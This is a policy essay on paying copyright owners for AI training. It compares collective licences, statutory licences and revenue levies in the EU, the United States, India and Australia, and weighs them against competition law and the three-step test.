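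The practitioners expect more owners to opt out of AI licences than of school photocopying licences. Large publishers may leave first, because they can get better terms from direct deals. The small owners who remain would then have a less attractive catalogue to license. Developers that already hold direct licences fear paying twice, although a CMO could reduce its fee to account for the works they have already licensed.

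### Bargaining power and competition law

A CMO's bargaining power depends heavily on how many works it can offer. Wolters Kluwer finds voluntary CMOs weak against the biggest AI companies, which can buy from large publishers directly and do without the rest. If the law lets a CMO license an entire category of works, a developer can clear them all in one contract but can't easily find another seller. The practitioners acknowledge that extending a licence this way makes it more valuable and gives the CMO more leverage. Swedish broadcasters have accused STIM of abusing this kind of power.

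The EU's 2014 directive on collective management requires such a CMO to negotiate in good faith, use objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and charge reasonable fees in relation to the economic value of the use. It must explain the criteria behind its fees. It may refuse a licence but must give reasons. Users must give the CMO any information they have that it needs to collect and distribute the money. This information could give owners better evidence of what a developer used than the public summaries under the AI Act, but only after the developer has agreed to a licence.

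In the broadcasters' case, decided in 2008, the Court of Justice accepted that STIM could charge a percentage of revenue if the fee was broadly proportionate to the amount of music broadcast, unless another method could measure the use more precisely without a disproportionate rise in costs. Under that reasoning, GEMA's 30 per cent is easier to defend for a service that only makes songs than for a general chatbot that occasionally quotes lyrics.

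The rule against discrimination could make CMOs cautious about early deals, because if STIM gave one start-up a low price, similar companies could ask for the same. The directive therefore lets a CMO offer later licensees different terms when the first licensee runs a new type of online service that has been available in the EU for less than three years.

Competition law also restricts owners who want to negotiate together. Rival publishers that simply agree on a price risk breaking the law in the EU and the United States. A CMO can defend a common price by showing that no single owner could offer the same licence. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), holding that a blanket licence for millions of songs wasn't automatically illegal price-fixing, though courts still had to weigh its effects. The two largest American music CMOs, ASCAP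 and BMI, operate under settlements with the Justice Department, and a federal judge can set their fees if they can't agree with a user. Their members may also license songs directly.

Under that reasoning, 100,000 bloggers who offer a joint licence have a good defence, because none of them could afford to negotiate alone. Five newspaper groups that already sell separate licences to OpenAI would have a much weaker one. Owners of any size would take a greater risk if they also agreed to refuse individual deals, because a developer could no longer avoid the common price by dealing with one of them.

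## Licences and levies imposed by law

Even an extended collective licence starts with a contract, so developers can avoid it by not signing. Only a legislature can make all developers pay or give them all permission at once, and a statutory licence does both. A levy is a charge on a product or on revenue that goes into a fund for creators. A levy alone does not give developers permission to train on copyrighted work, so in a country where training infringes copyright, a developer could pay it and still lose a lawsuit. Developers who propose a levy therefore ask for legal protection along with it.

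### The American licence for songs

The United States has used a statutory licence for songs for more than a century. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll, the punched paper that drives a player piano, was not a copy of the song, so its makers owed the composer nothing. Congress wanted composers to be paid but worried about one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, which had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers. A 1909 law gave composers a right over mechanical recordings, but once a composer had let one company record a song, the law allowed any other company to record it too, for 2 cents a copy.

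The licence is now section 115 of the US Copyright Act. It leaves songwriters some control. They decide who makes the first recording, and nobody can use the licence to put a song in a film or change its basic melody. The price has caused them more trouble, because Congress kept it at 2 cents until 1978, by which time inflation had removed more than four fifths of its value. The statutory rate has also worked as a ceiling, since a company that can always have the song at that rate has no reason to offer more. Many record contracts pay singers who write their own songs only three quarters of the statutory rate.

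Streaming strained the system because each service needed a separate licence for each of tens of millions of songs. Many services couldn't work out who owned some songs and streamed them without a valid licence. Songwriters sued, and Spotify settled one group of claims for $43 million. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced the song-by-song procedure with a blanket licence and set up the Mechanical Licensing Collective to run it. Streaming services report what people play, pay the royalties to the collective and cover its running costs. The act also let a service escape statutory damages for earlier infringements if it handed over the royalties it had failed to match to owners.

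In February 2021, 20 services handed the collective $424 million in unmatched royalties. Matching had often failed because a name was misspelled or a co-writer was missing from the records. The collective now matches about nine tenths of the royalties it receives. After holding the rest for at least three years, it may distribute the money to publishers it has identified, in proportion to their market share. An obscure songwriter's royalties can therefore go to Universal or Sony. Publishers, which gain from these distributions, hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the collective's board.

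All this happened in an industry with registers of songs, professional publishers and a log of every play, none of which exist for a web page about repairing bicycles. The American experience suggests that a statutory licence can allow use of a work when its owner refuses to deal, but doesn't help users find the owner.

### India's mandatory blanket licence

India has the most complete government proposal for AI training, published as a working paper by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade on 8 December 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers could train on every copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and would pay royalties set under the statute. *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, notes that the committee behind the paper rejected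 both the free mining exceptions that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted.

Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reports that under India's draft policy, developers would owe royalties only once they launch a model commercially. This protects a start-up whose model fails, but a company could train on Indian novels for years before their authors received any royalties. The royalties would be a share of revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee.

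LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reports that a new non-profit body would collect payments for AI training on behalf of members and non-members alike, and that publishers could not opt out of training on content that is freely available online. Owners would have to register to be paid. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* objects that money would go only to registered owners, through collective management organisations, and that projects such as Wikipedia would get nothing. Wikipedia's volunteers already let anyone reuse their text under an open licence, so there is little reason to pay them if the scheme is meant to compensate owners for a lost right, and more reason if it is meant to keep good text on the web.

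The plan has stalled. A second paper was due by February 2026, but the committee had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of American and international creative-industry groups, attributes the delay to opposition from the US government, creators and the technology sector. It quotes Nasscom, India's technology trade body, warning that a statutory licence could displace "commercial arrangements that are quietly working". The two groups agree on little else. Nasscom dissented from the working paper because it wanted a mining exception that would let developers train for free unless an owner opted out.

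### Australia's options

Australian law has no fair use defence and no exception for text and data mining, so a developer that trains a model there without licences will usually infringe copyright. The government ruled out a mining exception in October 2025. Anthropic has since said that it wants to invest heavily in Australia but can't efficiently find the many smaller copyright owners and license their work, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. In July 2026 AI companies proposed a fund for creatives. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) describes Anthropic as pushing for the right to train in Australia before its stock exchange listing.

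Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to take the creators' side on 15 July. He said that no company should use Australian works to train AI unless the artist has control, including over the price, and that "anything less, is theft". Hamilton Locke reports that the government was meanwhile consulting on three models: statutory licensing, collective licensing and voluntary arrangements.

Two months later Senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents in Parliament. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes their two options. The first would let a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies train on any Australian work that its owner had not protected. Under the second, developers would make deals with CMOs and similar bodies, which could also license the works of non-members in the same industry, much like a Nordic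 extended licence. Under both, owners who wanted to keep their work out would have to "digitally protect" it. The documents list compensation and control among their principles, but a poet who posts on an open website could keep control only by closing the site to readers.

The deal quota is the weaker option for owners. If a developer needs 20 deals and 500 companies could supply them, it can choose the 20 that ask for the least and may then train on the other 480 companies' unprotected works for free. Australia has tried something similar with news. A 2021 law allowed the government to force Google and Facebook into arbitration over payments to publishers, and both companies avoided this by signing deals voluntarily. Facebook declined to deal with the public broadcaster SBS and the academic news site The Conversation, and in 2024 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would not renew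 the deals it had made. A quota law would need to specify what happens to models already trained if the deals behind them lapse.

Ministers were also considering a safe harbour for developers that paid into a fund, according to a letter to Albanese from the News Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, and other groups. The groups called these proposals a mining exception "in all but name". That description fits the deal quota, because most owners would get no money and would have to act to keep their works out. It fits the extended licence less well, because non-members may be paid.

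In Recommendation 31 of its 24 November report, an Australian parliamentary committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid for the training of language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply (Karnika Bansal, *AI is learning from creators' work*, 2026). The committee did not say how the payments should work. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

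### The European levies

In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every company that commercially markets or operates AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the money would go to a central European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online, and licensing deals would continue for other uses.

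Mistral would gain from this plan. It trains in Europe, where it has to respect opt-outs, and competes with companies that trained elsewhere. A levy on European revenue would charge them all at the same rate, and the protection from liability would be worth most to a developer that can easily be sued in European courts. This helps explain why a developer would volunteer for a new tax, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one. ITPro's main criticism is that the plan would not pay individual creators for their work. A novelist whose books helped to train a model would have to apply for a grant like anyone else.

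European law already allows some collective spending of this kind. Many EU countries put a levy on blank discs, phones or other devices to compensate copyright owners for private copying, and Austria used to pay half of the proceeds to social and cultural institutions for artists. In 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this on condition that the institutions actually benefited the people entitled to compensation and did not discriminate against any of them. A fund that paid only for new European films might fail that condition if its money was meant to compensate authors worldwide for their existing works.

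In 2025, Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright*, from the think tank Open Future, proposed a levy on commercial AI systems. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (10 November 2026) develops the idea into a scheme that would pay copyright owners as well as institutions. Companies that commercially supply access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from model access into a single EU fund. The levy would apply wherever the training took place. Opt-outs under Article 4, the EU's exception for commercial text and data mining, would then no longer apply to training on publicly available content.

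Most of the fund would go through collective management organisations to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Creators could not waive their claim, so a publisher couldn't make them sign it away. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects such as Wikipedia, and public service media. Researchers would pay nothing. Developers who release open-source models would also pay nothing until somebody supplied those models commercially.

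The scheme would not cover retrieval, or content behind a paywall or another access control, whose owner could still refuse or negotiate. A newspaper with a paywall would therefore lose little, but a free-to-read newspaper that now uses robots.txt to tell AI developers to keep out would have to accept training or start restricting who can read its articles. The scheme also needs a rule for paywalled articles copied to open sites, since to a crawler they look like any other public page.

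Revenue is hard to calculate when a company uses its own model inside its office software, because it does not sell access to the model. Open Future would charge the company for "deemed" access, as if it had sold that access, but has not yet decided what unit to count. How a company classifies its product can also change what it owes. In 2024 Spotify began to count its main subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which reduced what it owed songwriters. The Mechanical Licensing Collective sued. A judge dismissed the case in January 2025 and later let the collective amend its claim.

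Open Future consulted Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs while drafting the proposal, but says it is solely responsible for the content.

| Proposal | What a developer does to become liable | Basis of payment | Who gets the money | How an owner keeps a work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, blanket licence | Launches a commercial system | Share of revenue | Registered owners, through CMOs | Impossible once the developer has lawful access |
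| Australia, deal quota | Seeks permission to train | Individual contracts | Owners with deals | Digital protection |
| Australia, extended licence | Signs with CMOs | Negotiated fees | Members and non-members | Digital protection |
| Australia, fund | Seeks the safe harbour | Undisclosed | Creatives, details undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Mistral, levy | Markets or operates a model in Europe | Revenue | New content and the cultural sector | Unspecified |
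| Open Future, EU fund | Supplies access to a model in the EU | EU revenue from model access | Rights holders, authors, performers and public institutions | Paywall or other access control |

The two European plans and India's base payments on revenue earned after training, so they are hard to avoid by moving servers abroad. But they can't protect developers from claims under another country's copyright law. A company that paid the EU fund in full could still be sued in New York over copies it made in Virginia.

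### The three-step test

Nearly every country has promised, in the Berne Convention or the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, to keep its copyright exceptions within the three-step test. A statutory licence counts as an exception because it takes away the owner's right to refuse. Section 115 has a separate basis in Article 13 of the Berne Convention, which expressly lets countries license the recording of songs if authors are fairly paid. The convention has no such article for AI training. It does let countries treat their own authors' works less generously at home, so India could impose its licence on Indian novels without breaching the convention, but most text on the web is foreign.

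The first step allows exceptions only in "certain special cases". A WTO panel explained in 2000 that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow. The panel was reviewing an American law that let bars and shops play the radio without paying for the music. The law failed the first step because it covered most restaurants and bars and almost half of all shops. A licence that lets any developer train on any published work is clear but hardly narrow. Its defenders can still argue that it is narrow because it covers only one kind of use, the automated analysis of works. This argument is stronger for a licence limited to training than for one that also covers retrieval and output.

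At the second step, the exception must not conflict with a work's "normal exploitation". The panel asked whether the free use competes with the ways owners normally make money from the right, in existing markets or in ones likely to become important. An exception for news archives, academic books and recorded music is hard to defend at this step, because developers already buy licences to train on them. Old forum posts don't raise this problem, since nobody sells them one by one. The EU's mining exception is easier to defend because it lets owners opt out, which India's proposal does not.

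The third step forbids "unreasonable" harm to the author's legitimate interests, and payment can help a licence meet it. The governments that adopted the test in Stockholm in 1967 gave the example of a company that made a fairly large number of photocopies, which might satisfy the third step if the law required the company to pay the author. But copying that conflicted with the work's normal exploitation failed the second step and was not allowed at all. On this traditional reading, a country can't make such a licence permissible by raising the royalty.

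Some scholars reject that reading. In 2008 a group organised by Germany's Max Planck Institute declared that the three steps should be weighed together, which would let a generous payment offset some interference with the market. A statutory licence would then be much more likely to pass the test. But the WTO panel applied the steps one at a time, so a government that relied on the declaration would be taking a risk.

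The risk is mostly diplomatic, because a publisher can't bring a case at the WTO. The United States lost the dispute over bars and shops and has never changed its law. Arbitrators valued the harm to European owners at about €1.2 million a year, and the United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for European music organisations to cover three years. In effect, it paid compensation instead of complying with the treaty. The test has more force in the EU, where it is also part of EU law and national courts have to apply it.

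The Digital Creators Coalition alleges further breaches in Australia's case, including a breach of its free trade agreement with the United States. It says a fund that paid only Australians would discriminate against foreign copyright owners. Governments may subsidise their own artists from ordinary taxes, so a fund that only gave out grants would be easy to defend. But if developers paid into the fund for permission to copy American books, the payment would look like a copyright royalty, and American authors would have a good claim to a share.

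### How much protection a developer would get

A legislature could make its licence more likely to pass by leaving out works whose owners already sell training licences. It might exclude news archives, commercial music, books from major publishers and everything behind a paywall, along with cases where the model has memorised a work. The licence would then mainly cover blogs, forums, small businesses' websites and similar material, for which no licensing market exists.

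Developers would then pay for protection against the owners least likely to sue. In the United States, most of those owners never registered their works in time to claim statutory damages, and in any country few could afford a lawyer. The newspapers, record companies and publishers that have brought most of the large cases would keep their full rights. A licence broad enough to stop those cases would take an existing source of income from these companies, so it would be the most likely to fail the second step of the three-step test.

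Open Future's plan seeks a compromise by treating paywalled works differently from those anyone can read for free. This distinction is practical because a crawler can detect a login page but not whether a publisher is negotiating a licence. It doesn't match the market very well, though, since some owners sell training licences for articles that are free to read. Such an owner could argue that the plan conflicts with normal exploitation, and the EU would have to answer that putting up a paywall is a reasonable way to preserve the right to sell.

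A narrow licence would still help cautious developers, such as a university spin-off or a European company with a large legal department, by letting them use the open web without checking billions of notices. Small owners could also pose a greater legal risk to developers by joining class actions. The Australian firm Shine Lawyers announced on 20 November 2026 that it was investigating a possible copyright class action against AI developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Karnika Bansal.

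### The economic case for statutory payment

Voluntary markets leave out small copyright owners for two reasons. Finding them and agreeing terms often costs more than their works are worth, and owners of similar works compete with each other. If 1,000 websites explain how to mend a puncture and a developer needs only ten, the price falls almost to zero, because each page already exists and its owner is better off accepting any payment than none. Yet the sites may be very valuable to the developer as a group, because if chatbots took their readers and they all closed, the next model would have nothing to learn from about new kinds of tyre.

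A statutory payment stops owners from undercutting one another. It also lets the developer use everything and gives owners a claim to some money, whereas an opt-out usually leaves the owner unpaid and the developer with gaps in its data. Whether the payment keeps websites about puncture repair open depends on how the fund divides the money, because an equal payment for every page ever written would go mostly to people who have stopped writing.

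A compulsory scheme can also reach companies that a voluntary one can't. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* says that a Dutch language model, which uses only licensed material, has "reinvented a levy by contract". The article points out that the large commercial developers would never join such an arrangement voluntarily, yet only their revenue would make it worth running.

The first objection to a statutory payment is that a committee has to guess the right price, whereas two parties who negotiate at least know what the deal is worth to them. The committee may also correct its mistakes as slowly as Congress corrected the 2-cent rate. A second objection is that a low statutory rate would damage existing deals. If the law let Meta train on News Corp's articles for a thousandth of what it pays now, News Corp could charge only for extras such as fast access and retrieval.

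In December 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended letting licensing markets "develop without interference", as quoted by ARIA (2025), the trade body for Australian record companies. The commission wanted to monitor these markets for about three years before considering new copyright exceptions. It also observed that most deals so far had covered high-value works with established owners. That is a good reason to let News Corp and the record companies negotiate, but waiting offers little to bloggers, whose market may be no different in three years.

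*Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief*, from the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute, proposes further conditions for a compulsory licence in the United Kingdom. The government would require developers to disclose their training data and submit to audits before they could take part in the British AI market. A scheme that pays each owner according to use would need this information. A levy on total revenue could work with much less, which is partly why it appeals to developers.

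### The case for no charge

Developers who oppose any payment can point out that training doesn't use up a work. A thousand companies can train on the same article, and people can still read it. Most of the pages in today's datasets were also written before anyone expected a training fee, so paying for them now can't have encouraged their authors to write them. But a fee would make models more expensive and might discourage new developers.

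*Generative AI and Copyright*, an economic model by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), supports this argument only in part. They found that letting developers train for free could benefit everyone when plenty of training data already exists. When data is scarce, free training can hurt creators and consumers, because creators produce less of the material used to train future models. The result suggests that free training is easier to defend for old text about settled subjects than for journalism, which must be produced daily.

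The large sums quoted in public debate usually come from studies whose sponsors have a stake in the outcome, and they rarely measure the effect of a copyright rule. Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, estimated in a 2023 report that generative AI could add 45 to 115 billion Australian dollars a year to the economy by 2030. Most of that would come from Australian businesses using AI, and they can use models trained in America. APRA AMCOS, the Australian CMO for songwriters, commissioned a 2024 study from the consultancy Goldmedia. The study forecast that 23 per cent of music creators' revenue in Australia and New Zealand would be at risk from AI by 2028. But a fully licensed music generator could also take work from composers, so this figure doesn't show how much of the loss a licence would prevent.

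Investment is the most concrete benefit that developers offer. According to Information Age, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said that the company wasn't ready to discuss training its models in Australia until the "gating problem" of copyright was solved. Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment". Anthropic had just agreed to lease part of a planned data centre in Queensland, where it expected to run its models but not train them unless the law changed. A strict copyright law therefore doesn't keep out all data centres, but it may keep out the largest ones, which developers build for training.

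### Charging for output

The Dutch copyright scholar Martin Senftleben argues in *Win-Win* that the law should free training from copyright claims and charge for what AI systems produce. A company would pay if it offered a system whose output could replace human writing, music or pictures. Collective management organisations (CMOs) would receive the money and use it to support human creators, for example through grants and social funds.

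This has several advantages over charging for training. The developer pays where it sells its service, so it can't avoid the charge by training in Singapore, and nobody has to prove which works it copied. The charge is also tied to the harm that worries most creators. An illustrator who loses a commission because the client generated the picture loses just as much whether or not her drawings were in the dataset. The developer of a system that only detects tumours in scans would pay nothing, however many copyrighted images the system was trained on, because its output doesn't compete with them.

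The weakness of such a levy is that it does not depend on what the developer copied. A developer that had licensed every work would pay the same levy as one that had scraped the web, and so would pay twice. The law could let it deduct what it had spent on licences, but regulators would then have to check those contracts for inflated prices and hidden services. Somebody would also have to decide which output replaces human work. A song generator's output plainly does, but a general assistant writes poems, emails and computer code in the same conversation, and its owner would have an incentive to describe it as a tool for emails to avoid the levy.

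An output levy may be easier to reconcile with the treaties if it is an ordinary tax on AI services. But Senftleben's plan also gives developers the freedom to train on copyrighted works, which is an exception to copyright like any other. A court could still ask whether that exception conflicts with a publisher's sales of training licences. The levy would help answer a claim of unreasonable harm only if it benefited the authors whose works developers had used, which would be hard to show if the money went to a fund for local artists.

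### Finding the people to pay

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has questioned whether a compulsory scheme for training data could work in practice. Someone would have to decide which works are eligible, find their owners, set a rate and distribute payments that might be too small to matter. These problems would remain even if legislators agreed that creators deserve to be paid.

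India's registration requirement would solve part of the problem, because the fund would pay only people who registered. That would limit the cost of searching for rightsholders and leave more money for each person paid. But it would also repeat the problem of unmatched song royalties on a larger scale, because a professional publisher would register 50,000 articles in an afternoon while most amateurs would never hear of the scheme. Openly excluding amateurs might be more honest, but it would be hard to justify when developers had copied their pages too.

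Levying a flat share of revenue addresses some of Samuelson's points, but less precisely, because it doesn't trace each work's contribution. The legislature only has to set a rate and list the groups to support. Open Future's share for libraries and open knowledge projects takes this approach. A few thousand institutions can put the money to sensible use, but dividing it among a billion page owners would give each about half a euro, too little to be useful. The further a scheme goes in this direction, the less it resembles payment for the use of anyone's work, and the harder it is to tell an individual author that the money has replaced her right to refuse.

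### Losing the right to refuse

Many creators would oppose a statutory licence even if it paid well. The Digital Creators Coalition says a "mere" entitlement to money would end owners' negotiations with developers. Some objections have little to do with price, and a royalty wouldn't resolve them. A memoirist may not want a chatbot trained on her account of an illness, and Aboriginal communities in Australia restrict who may see or repeat certain stories.

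The coalition also says that there is no market failure to justify a statutory licence. This is believable for its larger members, which can sell licences or afford to sue, but not for the open web, where almost no small owner has sold a licence for training. Ormston's offer to developers, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price", makes sense from a CMO that represents most of a country's songwriters, but nobody could make it on behalf of everyone who has written a web page.

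Most of the proposals that let owners refuse require them to hide their work to do so. An opt-out register like the one the European Commission is studying would let owners refuse without closing their work to readers, provided they knew about the register. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the Australian committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. A government that takes this finding literally can't adopt a licence that creators have no workable way to refuse.

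Karnika Bansal sees a conflict between the two developments of November. A payment scheme would allow training at a price, while the class action that Shine is investigating would rest on the claim that developers needed consent. The two could coexist if Parliament limited its scheme to future training and left past training to the courts. Developers will probably also ask for protection from old claims. Streaming services did so in 2018, but they had to pay the money they owed before they got it.
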